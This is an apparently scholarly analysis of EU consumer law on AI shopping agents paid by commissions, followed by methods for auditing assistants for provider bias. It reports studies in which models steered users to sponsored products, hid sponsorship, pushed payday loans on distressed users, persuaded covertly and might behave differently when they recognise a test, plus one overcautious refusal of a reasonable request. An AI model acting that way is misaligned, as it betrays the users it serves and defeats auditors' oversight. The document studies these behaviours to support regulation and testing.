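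The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which now plans to earn fees from its shopping agent, refused to sign. It still has to comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission has been able to investigate model providers, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

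The Code addresses dangers on the scale of a manipulated election. Hotel commissions fall below that scale, and nothing in the Code requires signatories to disclose or disregard them. The Code also applies only to companies that provide models, so a travel company that builds an assistant on another company's model has no duties under it, even if the travel company instructs the assistant to favour partner hotels.

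This code is easy to confuse with the separate code on marking AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations have signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The marking code supports article 50 of the AI Act, which since August 2026 has required companies to let people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Recent amendments to the Act postponed many other duties but left that date unchanged, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The traveller to Lyon will therefore learn that the adviser is a machine, but article 50 doesn't require anyone to disclose who pays for the advice.

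### Whether existing law is enough

The best argument for leaving the law unchanged is that hardly anyone has tried to enforce it. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission found no immediate need to ban more dark patterns or addictive designs in AI systems. It thought that article 5 already covers the worst of them, and that the UCPD and the DSA may cover others. Most of the member states it consulted also saw no reason to change the list of bans, mainly because they had little experience with it. The same authorities would enforce any new prohibition, and many of them were still being set up.

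That argument is sound on timing, but the review offers little evidence about everyday disloyalty. The Commission received 547 responses to its consultation, and just over 10% proposed further bans. It counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the existing list. It also examined 3,791 AI incidents from a database that relies mostly on media reports. A journalist may report a suicide or a deepfake scam, but a traveller who paid €30 too much doesn't know it. The Commission also looked only for practices that are "particularly harmful and abusive", a standard that excludes the hotel case.

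The Commission's own guidelines support the view that the law leaves a gap, because they exclude manipulative and deceptive systems from article 5 of the AI Act if those systems are unlikely to cause significant harm. There are good reasons for that threshold. Fines can reach 7% of turnover, so a ban on every small nudge would make providers afraid of ordinary persuasion, and "manipulation" is too vague a term to justify such a penalty without some limit. But the threshold leaves most everyday disloyalty by AI assistants to consumer law.

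Consumer law already prohibits an AI assistant from lying about available rooms, and in most cases from hiding a commission that affects its advice. These practices are mainly difficult to prove, and a new prohibition that required the same proof would be no easier to enforce. The law does leave a gap for preferences that the provider discloses and for flattery that sells nothing. OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI withdrew that promise and clearly told users that partners' hotels come first, ChatGPT could book the €140 room and OpenAI would probably break none of these laws.

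## The proposed EU rule on AI shopping agents

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would require an AI agent whose provider has a financial interest in a sale to tell the user about that interest and get their approval before completing the purchase. Present EU law probably requires only that the provider clearly disclose its commission.

The DFA would also replace the UCPD. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the new regulation carries over the directive's general clause, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its blacklist. It adds a chapter on digital fairness, where articles 26 and 27 cover automated contracts.

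### Which systems the proposal covers

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. The law firm William Fry points out in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that this covers far more than conversational assistants. A program that reorders household supplies unprompted would count. The definition also doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that another law firm, Bristows, therefore thinks it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

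The wording resembles that of the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The Commission's version also requires legal effects for the user, which limits it to software that can legally commit someone.

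Both definitions depend on what the software can do. A provider therefore couldn't escape article 26 by making users approve every purchase, because the software could still buy without them. The article would apply to any trader that makes such a system available to consumers, whether the system is an independent agent that buys from many shops or a retailer's own assistant. Unlike the AI Act's code of practice, it would also bind a travel company that builds an agent on another company's model.

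The proposal treats the agent as acting for the consumer. William Fry compares this with a recent American case about Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. A federal appeals court lifted Amazon's preliminary injunction against Perplexity about three months before the Commission's proposal. On the evidence it had, the court held that the user directing the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under US computer fraud law. If the agent represents the buyer, a payment to it from the seller looks much more suspicious than the same payment to a shop assistant.

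### Three levels of autonomy

When consumers first use an agent, they would have to choose how much it may do alone:

- **Confirm everything:** the agent proposes each contract and the user approves or refuses it.
- **Confirm some contracts:** the user sets the criteria, such as a maximum price or a date when the permission runs out.
- **Confirm nothing:** the agent concludes contracts by itself.

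The provider would have to confirm the choice on a durable medium that the user can keep, such as an email, and offer clear controls for the agent's settings. Users could change their choice at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the main facts about the contract, including the price and who the seller is.

According to the recitals, consumers also keep their rights when they use an agent, even at the highest level of autonomy. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so someone whose agent has bought the wrong thing can usually send it back, though often at their own expense.

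Article 26(4)(b) overrides the user's choice of level when someone pays the provider for suggesting the contract, or when the provider has another conflict of interest involving the seller. The agent must then disclose the payment or conflict and ask the user to confirm the contract, even if the user chose never to confirm anything.

### Buying a dishwasher

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a dishwasher for less than €500, and it finds two that suit the user equally well. One costs €425 and earns the agent's provider no commission. The other costs €450 and earns the provider a 5% commission, or €22.50. The table shows what would happen with each choice. At the middle level, the user has asked to confirm only purchases above €500.

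| Level the user chose | Agent selects the €425 machine | Agent selects the €450 machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm everything | Shows price and seller, then waits for approval | Shows price and seller, discloses the commission, then waits for approval |
| Confirm above €500 | Buys it | Must stop, disclose the commission and ask |
| Confirm nothing | Buys it | Must stop, disclose the commission and ask |

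At the first level, the rule adds only a notice, since the agent already had to ask before buying. At the other two, the agent must now ask before making a purchase it would otherwise have made automatically. The rule does not prevent the agent from selecting the €450 machine at any level. The user sees a dishwasher within budget, a seller's name and a sentence about commission, and can press "Buy".

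The user also doesn't learn from the commission disclosure that the €425 machine exists. A careful user might respond to the notice by looking elsewhere, but would then be doing the searching they had delegated to the agent. If the notice included the fact that an equally suitable machine costs €25 less, most people would presumably refuse. An authority could argue that leaving out the cheaper machine is a misleading omission under the rules that the DFA takes over from the UCPD. It would then have to show that the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

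Under the rule, users can see that the agent has chosen the more expensive machine and can reject it. Whether the rule also discourages the provider from steering users to that machine depends on how often they reject it. If 800 of 1,000 users confirm the €450 machine, they together pay €20,000 more than necessary and the provider earns €18,000. If only 300 confirm, the provider still earns €6,750, whereas it would earn nothing by always selecting the cheaper machine. The commission stops being worthwhile only if the interruptions drive away enough users that the provider loses, on average, more than €18 in business per interruption in the first case and more than €6.75 in the second.

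The law firm William Fry expects the rule to favour providers funded by subscriptions. Their agents may act alone within the user's instructions, while an agent funded by commissions, affiliate fees or sponsored placements must ask the user's permission for each purchase. The firm describes this as a duty of loyalty written as a product specification. It is right that the rule gives providers a reason to choose subscriptions, but the duty is weaker than the one a human agent owes, because an AI agent can comply with article 26(4)(b) by asking permission to make a poor purchase.

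The advantage for subscription services may also be small for now. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which consumers seemed comfortable with AI advice but mostly weren't ready to let an agent control their money. People who want to approve every purchase anyway lose little when an agent must ask for approval because it earns a commission.

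If the commissions were swapped, so that the €425 dishwasher carried a 5% commission and the €450 one carried none, the agent would have to interrupt the user to buy the cheaper machine but could buy the more expensive one without interrupting. A provider that wants its agent to seem effortless would then have a reason to avoid the better deal. This happens because the duty applies whenever there is a payment, whether or not the payment affects the agent's choice. The flaw is probably worth accepting, because the alternative is to prove in each case what the agent would have bought without the payment.

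### What an authority would have to prove

Earlier rules on paid ranking let companies argue that a payment didn't buy the ranking. The French rule requires a notice beside a hotel only if a payment influenced the hotel's ranking, and the UCPD's blacklist entry applies only to payments made "specifically" for a higher position. Article 26(4)(b) has neither condition. An authority would have to show that the agent proposed a contract, that the provider received a payment for it or had a conflict of interest, and that the agent either didn't disclose this or didn't wait for confirmation.

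Under article 5(4)(c), a breach of the digital fairness chapter is unfair in itself, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, so the authority wouldn't have to show that anyone chose differently. In the dishwasher case, it could skip the argument about average consumers and material distortion, which became more demanding after *Compass Banca*. It could make a test purchase to see whether the agent paused and check the payment records to see whether the agent should have.

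Courts would still have to decide how broadly to interpret "conflict of interest". The recitals mention sponsored suggestions and preferences for a merchant's products, according to the William Fry analysis in Legal 500. Advertising is a harder case. An OpenAI agent might buy a dishwasher from a shop that paid for advertisements in ChatGPT last month but paid nothing for this sale. If courts treated that as a conflict, the agent would have to stop for almost every large retailer, and the notices would mean little. But under a narrower reading, a shop could spend heavily on advertising in the hope of better treatment by the agent, and the agent would not have to tell the user.

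A retailer's own assistant raises a similar problem. When a supermarket's agent proposes the supermarket's washing powder, the provider and the merchant are the same company. That company clearly has an interest in the sale, but it is unclear whether the article covers a company's conflict of interest with itself. The reading that is better for consumers would at least require disclosure when a brand pays the supermarket to have its powder proposed first.

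### Fines and who imposes them

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only for widespread infringements with an EU dimension. National authorities would handle other infringements. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum national fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million where turnover data are unavailable.

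The two bases can give very different maximum fines. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, of which €100 million comes from the countries concerned. A national authority could be limited to fining it €4 million, while the Commission could fine it up to €60 million. If the provider has a one-in-eight chance of receiving the maximum fine, the expected fine is €500,000 from the national authority or €7.5 million from the Commission. These amounts equal the sales commission on about 22,000 and 333,000 dishwashers respectively.

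The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, so it can't fine companies under the UCPD, a directive that works through national laws. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this the most important reason for turning the directive into a regulation. The Commission's new powers also depend on a separate proposal to revise the EU's regulation on consumer protection cooperation. If Parliament and the Council adopted the DFA but removed central enforcement from that proposal, the 6% fine would lose most of its force.

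A regulation would also avoid a weakness of article L.111-7. A provider in Dublin couldn't object that France was imposing an extra duty, since the same duty would apply in Ireland. But Dolejš notes that a regulation would leave member states little room for stricter rules. If the final text only requires agents to disclose and ask, France probably couldn't require them to buy the €425 machine.

### Manipulative screens and automated sellers

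A provider could use the confirmation screen itself to manipulate consumers, for example by putting "Buy now" on a large green button and "No, I'd rather keep searching for hours" in small grey letters below. Article 10 bans designing, organising or operating any online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour.

The ban comes with a blacklist of 62 prohibited practices, ten of them dark patterns, according to Dolejš. The dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The grey button would probably fall under the second. The Commission could add patterns through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers it to adopt. It could then respond faster if agents started using new tricks, though EU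 Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether such an important part of the law may be left to the Commission.

Article 10 would also help protect users in ordinary conversations, because it does not require significant harm and it covers ChatGPT, which is mostly outside the DSA's ban on dark patterns. An assistant that claims to be lonely when a user tries to cancel a subscription could breach it, if a court accepts that the words a model generates are part of how a company operates its interface. Flattery that only prolongs a chat is less clearly a breach. "Manipulate" is also a broad term, and a case about it could take as long as the cases on addictive design.

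Article 27 concerns transactions in which both sides use automated systems, such as an agent buying from a shop's sales software. It eases the duties to provide information, which makes some sense because software doesn't need information laid out for a human reader. But the consumer may still need that information later, for example if a dishwasher doesn't fit. Easing these duties should not affect the notice about commissions, because the agent owes that notice to its own user and the shop's software isn't involved.

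Article 29 is an anti-circumvention rule, and how much it matters would depend on how providers arranged their payments. A provider could have a shop pay the commission to a sister company, or charge the shop an annual "technology fee" instead. The words "any conflict of interest" might already cover both arrangements. If they don't, article 29 is the obvious basis for a challenge.

### Where the protection runs out

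Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts. A chatbot that recommends the €450 dishwasher and links to the shop may earn the same €22.50, but it falls outside the definition if it can't buy anything. The user would then have only the general rules on misleading practices. The article is less clear about an assistant that can buy but only recommends a product. Its provider is paid for proposing a contract, which fits the article's wording, but the agent has no purchase to hold back while it waits for confirmation.

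This limit matters a great deal at present because most people want advice from AI but still make the purchase themselves. A provider can also avoid the notice, and still keep its commission, by removing the checkout and sending users to the shop for the last step. There, users will be asked to confirm the purchase but won't be told who paid for the recommendation.

Article 26 also excludes financial services. It would require an agent to disclose a commission on a dishwasher that costs €25 too much, but not on the mortgage in the earlier example, which costs €20,400 too much. One reason for the exclusion is that EU financial law has its own rules on conflicts of interest, for instance for investment advisers. Those rules may not bind a general-purpose assistant, because that depends on whether its provider counts as an adviser or intermediary, which providers will usually deny. The proposal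 keeps the UCPD's exception that lets member states adopt stricter rules for financial services, so national parliaments could fill this gap.

Some conflicts of interest will leave no record of a payment for the contract in question. Suppose a provider trains its agent on past sessions and treats those that earned more revenue as successes. The agent may learn to favour shops that pay well, and continue to favour them after the payments end. Such a shop would then pay nothing when the agent recommends its dishwasher, and no employee would have decided to favour the shop. An authority might call this a conflict of interest, but it would need evidence about the training to detect it.

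A conflict of interest can also arise at the company that supplies the agent's options. In a deal like the one between Meta and Expedia, the agent chooses from hotels that a booking company supplies. If the booking company lists high-commission hotels first and the agent picks from the top, the traveller gets a biased choice even if the agent's provider earns the same fee on every room. The agent would have to disclose its provider's fee, but the notice would be the same for every hotel.

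Some users will also confirm out of habit. Suppose an agent places 20 household orders a month and earns a commission on 15 of them. Article 26(4)(b) would then require 15 confirmations a month, or 180 a year, and after a few weeks many people will approve them without reading. A confirmation is still better than a notice in the terms, because it stops the purchase until the user acts. But it protects best when it is rare. If nearly every agent depends on commissions, the warning about a €450 dishwasher will look the same as the warnings about routine household orders.

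### Reactions and the next step

The German law professor Christoph Busch did much to put agents on the agenda. In August 2025, MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) summarised his argument that without specific rules for agents, the DFA would leave consumers vulnerable and businesses unsure of the law. Others had also worked on the subject, including the European Law Institute, whose *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* includes design requirements for such assistants, and the Brussels think tank CERRE, which published the report *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*.

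According to Dolejš, Busch now calls articles 26 and 27 the most innovative part of the proposal and says the duty to disclose should keep AI agents from becoming "double agents". His approval is unsurprising, since the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave their first assessments of the whole draft in *Digitalregeln* two days after it appeared. There, Busch argued that the draft fits well into existing law because it deals with matters the DSA and the AI Act leave open, including shopping agents.

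Consumer groups had asked for some of this beforehand. The Portuguese association DECO warned in its *POSITION PAPER DFA* (2025) that people often don't realise a chatbot has concluded a contract for them, or that default settings have nudged them into it. It wanted explicit consent, and the compulsory choice of an autonomy level meets that demand fairly directly. The European consumer organisation BEUC asked for broader changes in its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), such as updating the basic concepts of consumer law and ending misleading design. After the proposal was published, critics accused the Commission of choosing to "bow to the tech bros", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

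Industry mostly objects to having a new law at all. *Digital fairness* (2025), by the technology association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that a DFA would duplicate rules that are already flexible enough. That is largely true for hidden commissions, but no existing consumer rule requires the compulsory pause. EuroCommerce and two other retail associations asked Parliament and the Council to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, complained of overlapping duties and compliance costs.

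The German e-commerce association bevh made a more specific complaint. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), its lawyer Elisa Rudolph criticised vague legal terms, citing the rules on advertising to vulnerable consumers. The same criticism applies to "conflict of interest" in article 26, and it deserves an answer. Legislators could list the payments and ownership links that always count as conflicts, without weakening the rule.

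Academics have barely begun to assess the agent rules. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) found many valuable ideas in the proposal but had doubts about its scope and coherence. They left AI agents for later analysis.

The Commission's proposal, the latest formal step, now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which have yet to take positions and can change any of these articles. The rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation enters into force. According to a timetable that accompanies statements by Busch and colleagues, the whole act would be binding by 2030 at the latest. Until the rules apply, an agent that buys the €450 dishwasher is subject to the UCPD.

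## How to test whether an AI assistant favours its provider

OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence ChatGPT's answers. To check this, a regulator has to find out what ChatGPT would have recommended if no advertiser had paid OpenAI, and a single answer doesn't show that.

### Why an assistant is harder to check than a ranked list

An inspector can record the order in which a booking site lists hotels and compare it with their prices, ratings and commissions. But an AI assistant may recommend one hotel in Lyon now and a different one a minute later, because language models normally generate text partly at random.

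An assistant's answer also depends on the conversation, including the questions the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) treats those questions as a possible form of steering. For instance, an assistant could ask a traveller about breakfast and soundproofing but never about price, then recommend the more expensive hotel. A test misses this kind of steering if the inspector states every preference in the first message, because the assistant then has nothing to ask.

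An assistant often gives no list. It may name one hotel, or describe three, some more favourably than others, so the inspector needs a rule for what counts as a recommendation. Under the rule in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), an answer that recommends a product still counts if it adds a generic caveat, such as advice to try a demo first.

The order in which an assistant receives its options can affect which one it picks. *PriceBench* (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels, and repeated each choice with the options in a different order. Five models picked the first option regardless of price or quality, so anyone who controlled the order would control 88–100% of their bookings. A provider could therefore favour its partners by listing them first, without instructing the model to favour them. An inspector who doesn't shuffle the options could also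 wrongly conclude that a model prefers the partner's hotel when it is only picking the first one listed.

### The comparison test

The main test is to give the assistant the same requests with and without a commercial incentive and compare its recommendations. To test hotel recommendations in Lyon, for example, an inspector could write 100 requests in the words of ordinary travellers. The assistant would answer each request ten times while one hotel pays a 10% commission and ten times while it pays nothing, with a new conversation for each answer. Whoever scores the 2,000 answers shouldn't know which ones were given while the hotel was paying.

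Suppose the assistant recommends the partner hotel in 30% of the 1,000 answers without the commission and in 36% of the 1,000 with it. Some difference would appear by chance even if the commission had no effect. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The observed 6-point difference is about 2.9 times as large. The table shows how the same difference looks with smaller and larger groups.

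| Answers in each group | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | Plausible range for the true difference (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 4.7 points | 1.3 | −3 to +15 points |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 2.9 | +2 to +10 points |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 6.4 | +4 to +8 points |

Researchers usually want a difference of at least about two standard errors. If the commission had no effect, a gap of 1.3 standard errors or more would turn up in about one test in five, which is too often to support a finding against the provider. A gap of 2.9 or more would turn up in about one test in 240. The small test doesn't show that the assistant is unbiased either, since its result is compatible with a bias of 15 points.

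Detecting a small bias requires a very large sample. An inspector would need about 33,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 31%. Yet across a million two-night bookings like the one in Lyon, a rise of one percentage point would bring the provider 10,000 more bookings and €280,000 more in commission.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector ran only one test and used a reasonable variety of requests. A thousand answers to a single question are weak evidence about other questions. An inspector who tests 20 kinds of product and reports any difference above two standard errors has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold should then be about three standard errors, which the 2.9 in the example would just miss.

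This arithmetic doesn't account for scoring mistakes. Researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge, decide what each answer recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score the same 1,000 replies. The share that recommended a sponsored flight was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. In an early version of the test, one judge reached its length limit before giving a verdict, and the rate came out at 4.7%. A judge that is equally strict with both groups distorts a comparison less, but people should still check a sample of its decisions.

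### Finding a version without the incentive

In a laboratory test, researchers write the incentive themselves and put it in the system instructions, the text that a company gives a model before the user's first message and that users normally don't see. This allows a clean comparison, but it only shows how the model responds to the researchers' instructions, which may be quite different from those written by the company that runs the assistant.

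An inspector can test the product people actually use by comparing it with versions where the incentive is missing. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI's advertising test excluded its more expensive plans and the API, the interface software developers use to access the models. A test through the API would therefore miss the advertising. An inspector could compare free accounts with ad-free paid ones, but if the plans run different models, a difference in their answers might have nothing to do with ads.

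Staggered launch dates allow a better comparison. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, reports that the ads were already running in the United States when they reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March 2026. An inspector could have recorded answers in Canada and the United States before and after the Canadian launch. A new version of the model would probably have changed the answers in both countries, but any effect of the ads should have appeared only in Canada. This test works only if someone starts collecting answers before the launch.

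Little testing of this kind seems to exist. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) know of only one audit of ads in a publicly available chatbot. It found that ChatGPT shows its ads below the answer and separate from it. This supports part of OpenAI's promise, but it doesn't show whether the answer would have been the same without advertisers.

### What models do when a company has sponsors

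Owens and Law's evidence that most models nudge users towards sponsored products comes from an experiment in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). Wu, Liu and colleagues gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The system instructions encouraged the models to favour airlines that paid the site a commission, but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a general tendency to recommend one airline couldn't explain the results.

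Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. A company could therefore get biased advice from most of these models with a short piece of text and no retraining. The figures don't show that any travel site gives its assistant such instructions, and they don't describe today's assistants, because the developers have since released newer models.

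Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on twelve models and found average rates of 47% for the ten with openly available weights and 53% for the two from OpenAI. Their result for GPT-4o was 45%, whereas the original study implied about 71%. OpenAI had most likely changed the model and kept the name. An inspector should therefore collect both groups of answers at the same time, and save them.

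Several details of the two studies would affect how an inspector designs a test:

- **The size of the commission hardly mattered.** When Maier and colleagues raised it from 1% to 20%, GPT-3.5's rate moved by at most 7 points. A test that compares a small commission with a large one could therefore miss a strong bias. The comparison group needs no commission at all.
- **The user's apparent wealth mattered a lot.** Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Results from one type of user may not hold for another.
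- **The wording of the request could hide the bias.** When users asked for a neutral comparison table first, and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate for the ten open models fell from 47% to 1%. An inspector who writes careful, methodical requests may find an honest assistant where ordinary users find a biased one.
- **Reassuring instructions didn't guarantee loyal advice.** Told to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A regulator who reads such an instruction still has to test the assistant.

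Wu and colleagues also had users ask to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but on average the models did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. An authority that checked only whether the assistant's claims were true would have missed the undisclosed sponsorship.

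The worst results came when Maier and colleagues instructed the models to promote payday lenders and a user described being in financial distress. The twelve models promoted a payday loan in 1,158 of 1,200 trials. This count comes from a simple keyword search, so it doesn't depend on a judge.

### How sponsored advice affects people

These experiments measured what models recommend. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such advice. In the study, 2,012 regular readers of e-books chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers made one book in five "sponsored" at random, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

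| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

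Conversation alone made little difference to the sponsored share, but instructing the five models in the experiment to persuade users more than doubled it. The models did this partly by writing 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and by adding doubts and warnings to their descriptions of the alternatives. An inspector can also measure this by comparing how an assistant describes the same hotel when the hotel pays a commission and when it doesn't.

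The labels reduced the sponsored share by 5.7 percentage points, which is about 1.6 standard errors. Labels may help a little, but the experiment, with about 400 people in each group, was too small to confirm it. They clearly didn't undo the persuasion, which suggests that rules relying on disclosure alone may not be enough.

It is less clear whether the participants lost anything. Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of their book, and those who had used a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as the others. The books were all popular and cheap, so persuaded readers may have been just as happy with theirs. A traveller who pays €30 extra for an equally suitable room loses a measurable amount, so researchers should repeat the experiment with products whose prices differ.

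### Benchmarks of manipulative behaviour

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models to compare their scores. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Three judge models scored the replies of 14 models, and such behaviour occurred in 48% of conversations. Attempts to build a false friendship with the user appeared in 77% of the relevant conversations, and flattery that reinforces the user's opinions in 13%.

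The *DarkBench* category closest to self-preferencing is brand bias, where a model makes its own developer or products look better than rivals. The average rate was 29%, but GPT-4 reached 64% and Mistral 7B only 1%. These are old models, and the rates are hard to interpret because an assistant that ranks its developer's product first might be right, and *DarkBench* doesn't repeat the question with the incentive removed. The judges may also be biased, since Google's Gemini, one of the three, rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two did.

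Later benchmarks cover more kinds of manipulation. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has 401 examples in seven categories of harm, with a safe and an unsafe reply to each. *CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation over several turns, because an assistant may wear a user down gradually without any one message looking bad. It also reviews earlier benchmarks and finds their coverage incomplete. One of these, *ChatbotManip*, covers eight strategies in four everyday settings.

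When testing agents, researchers can sometimes check what the software did instead of relying on judges. In one task in *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asks an agent to move every item rated below 4.2 from an Amazon shopping cart to a wish list. One item is a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. The evaluator only has to check whether the umbrella is still in the cart and whether the agent claimed to have finished. The umbrella's rating makes the right answer a matter of fact, as the official stars did in the French case against Google.

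*SusBench* (2025) tests whether agents fall for dark patterns on other companies' websites, using 313 tasks on 55 sites. An agent could score well by ignoring every fake countdown and still prefer hotels that pay its provider.

### The Loyal Agent Evals

The closest thing to a test of legal loyalty is *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), which the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned. Greenwood wrote a contract in which an agent's provider accepts duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure, and a second file that sets out what the agent may buy. A model receives these duties and limits as instructions and responds to 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. Seven automatic checks and a judge model score the responses.

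The only model tested was GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small one. It passed the judge's overall assessment in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. It failed the other seven consumer scenarios by being too cautious, and an agent that refuses reasonable requests isn't serving its user, even if it never takes a commission. In one scenario, the model refused to recommend a restaurant because its instructions listed only Apple and Amazon as approved sellers.

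The results provide very little evidence about conflicts of interest, because that check applied to only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but even an agent that favoured paying sellers in 60% of cases would do so about 6% of the time. In one scenario, the model passed after suggesting three televisions and offering to buy one, although it hadn't explicitly disclosed any affiliate links. The evaluation also doesn't compare each response with the model's response to the same scenario when the seller pays nothing, so it can't measure how much the payment changed the advice.

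Greenwood acknowledges most of these limits. An earlier version of the evaluation counted a scenario as passed when it contained no conflict of interest to detect, but the 2026 version marks such scenarios as not applicable. Greenwood also notes that the scenarios aren't a sample of real requests, and that the evaluation doesn't cover long conversations or incentives from training. The evaluation is more useful as a template for turning a contract into checks than as evidence that agents are loyal.

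### What outside tests cannot show

A comparison test can show a clear bias towards the partner hotel without showing whether anyone at the provider intended it. *DarkBench* concluded that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, but its scores can't establish intent. A model may favour a brand because its training data contained more praise of that brand than of others. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked for advice in different fields repeatedly put AI at the top of their recommendations, although no sponsor was involved. Under consumer law, an authority often doesn't need to prove intent, but intent may affect the size of a fine.

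The cause is just as hard to identify from outside. An assistant might favour its provider because its system instructions mention partners, or because its training rewarded sales. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) makes a similar point about political bias, and calls for new methods to separate bias that comes from a developer's safety rules from bias in the training data. *The Illusion of Choice*, a controlled experiment on decision support, combined manipulated sources with instructions to reframe the evidence, and found that the accuracy of people's decisions fell by up to 50 percentage points. Someone who saw only those decisions couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the sources and how much from the instructions.

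The bias may also come from another company. Agents often get information from outside tools, such as a shop's product search. Pouryousef and colleagues examined more than 100,000 publicly accessible tool servers and found signs of advertising on only 579. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they collected carried an explicit "sponsored" label. An agent that treats an unlabelled ad as an ordinary search result may present it to the user as one, and its provider may earn nothing from the sale.

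An outside test also can't rule out that the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test. Thousands of similar questions from new accounts look unusual, and a choice between two hotels that differ only in price and commission looks artificial. The provider could identify the test accounts and treat them differently, or the model could respond to the artificial wording without anyone having planned it. An inspector can reduce the risk by sending realistic requests from ordinary accounts.

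### The records an investigator needs

Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are difficult to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. The records an auditor would need depend on the question they are trying to answer.

| Question | Records |
| --- | --- |
| Did the provider intend the bias? | Contracts with sellers and advertisers; internal messages and product plans; the provider's own tests of how changes affect revenue |
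| Did instructions or outside information cause it? | Every version of the system instructions, with dates; the options and tool results that the assistant received |
| Did training cause it? | Training objectives, including any reward for sales or time spent; copies of the model from before and after that training |
| Does the assistant behave differently in tests? | Logs of ordinary conversations; any rules for treating particular accounts differently |

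A contract that promises a hotel more recommendations in return for a higher commission would be strong evidence of intent. So would a provider's decision to keep a new instruction after learning from an internal test that it raised commissions and overcharged users.

To find the cause, investigators can change one thing at a time. They can delete the sentence about partners from the system instructions, run the same 1,000 requests again, and see whether the share falls from 36% back to 30%. If it doesn't, they can shuffle the hotels in the list the assistant receives. A preference that comes from training would remain after both changes, and even after every commission was set to zero. In that case, investigators need to run the requests on the model as it was before the suspect training.

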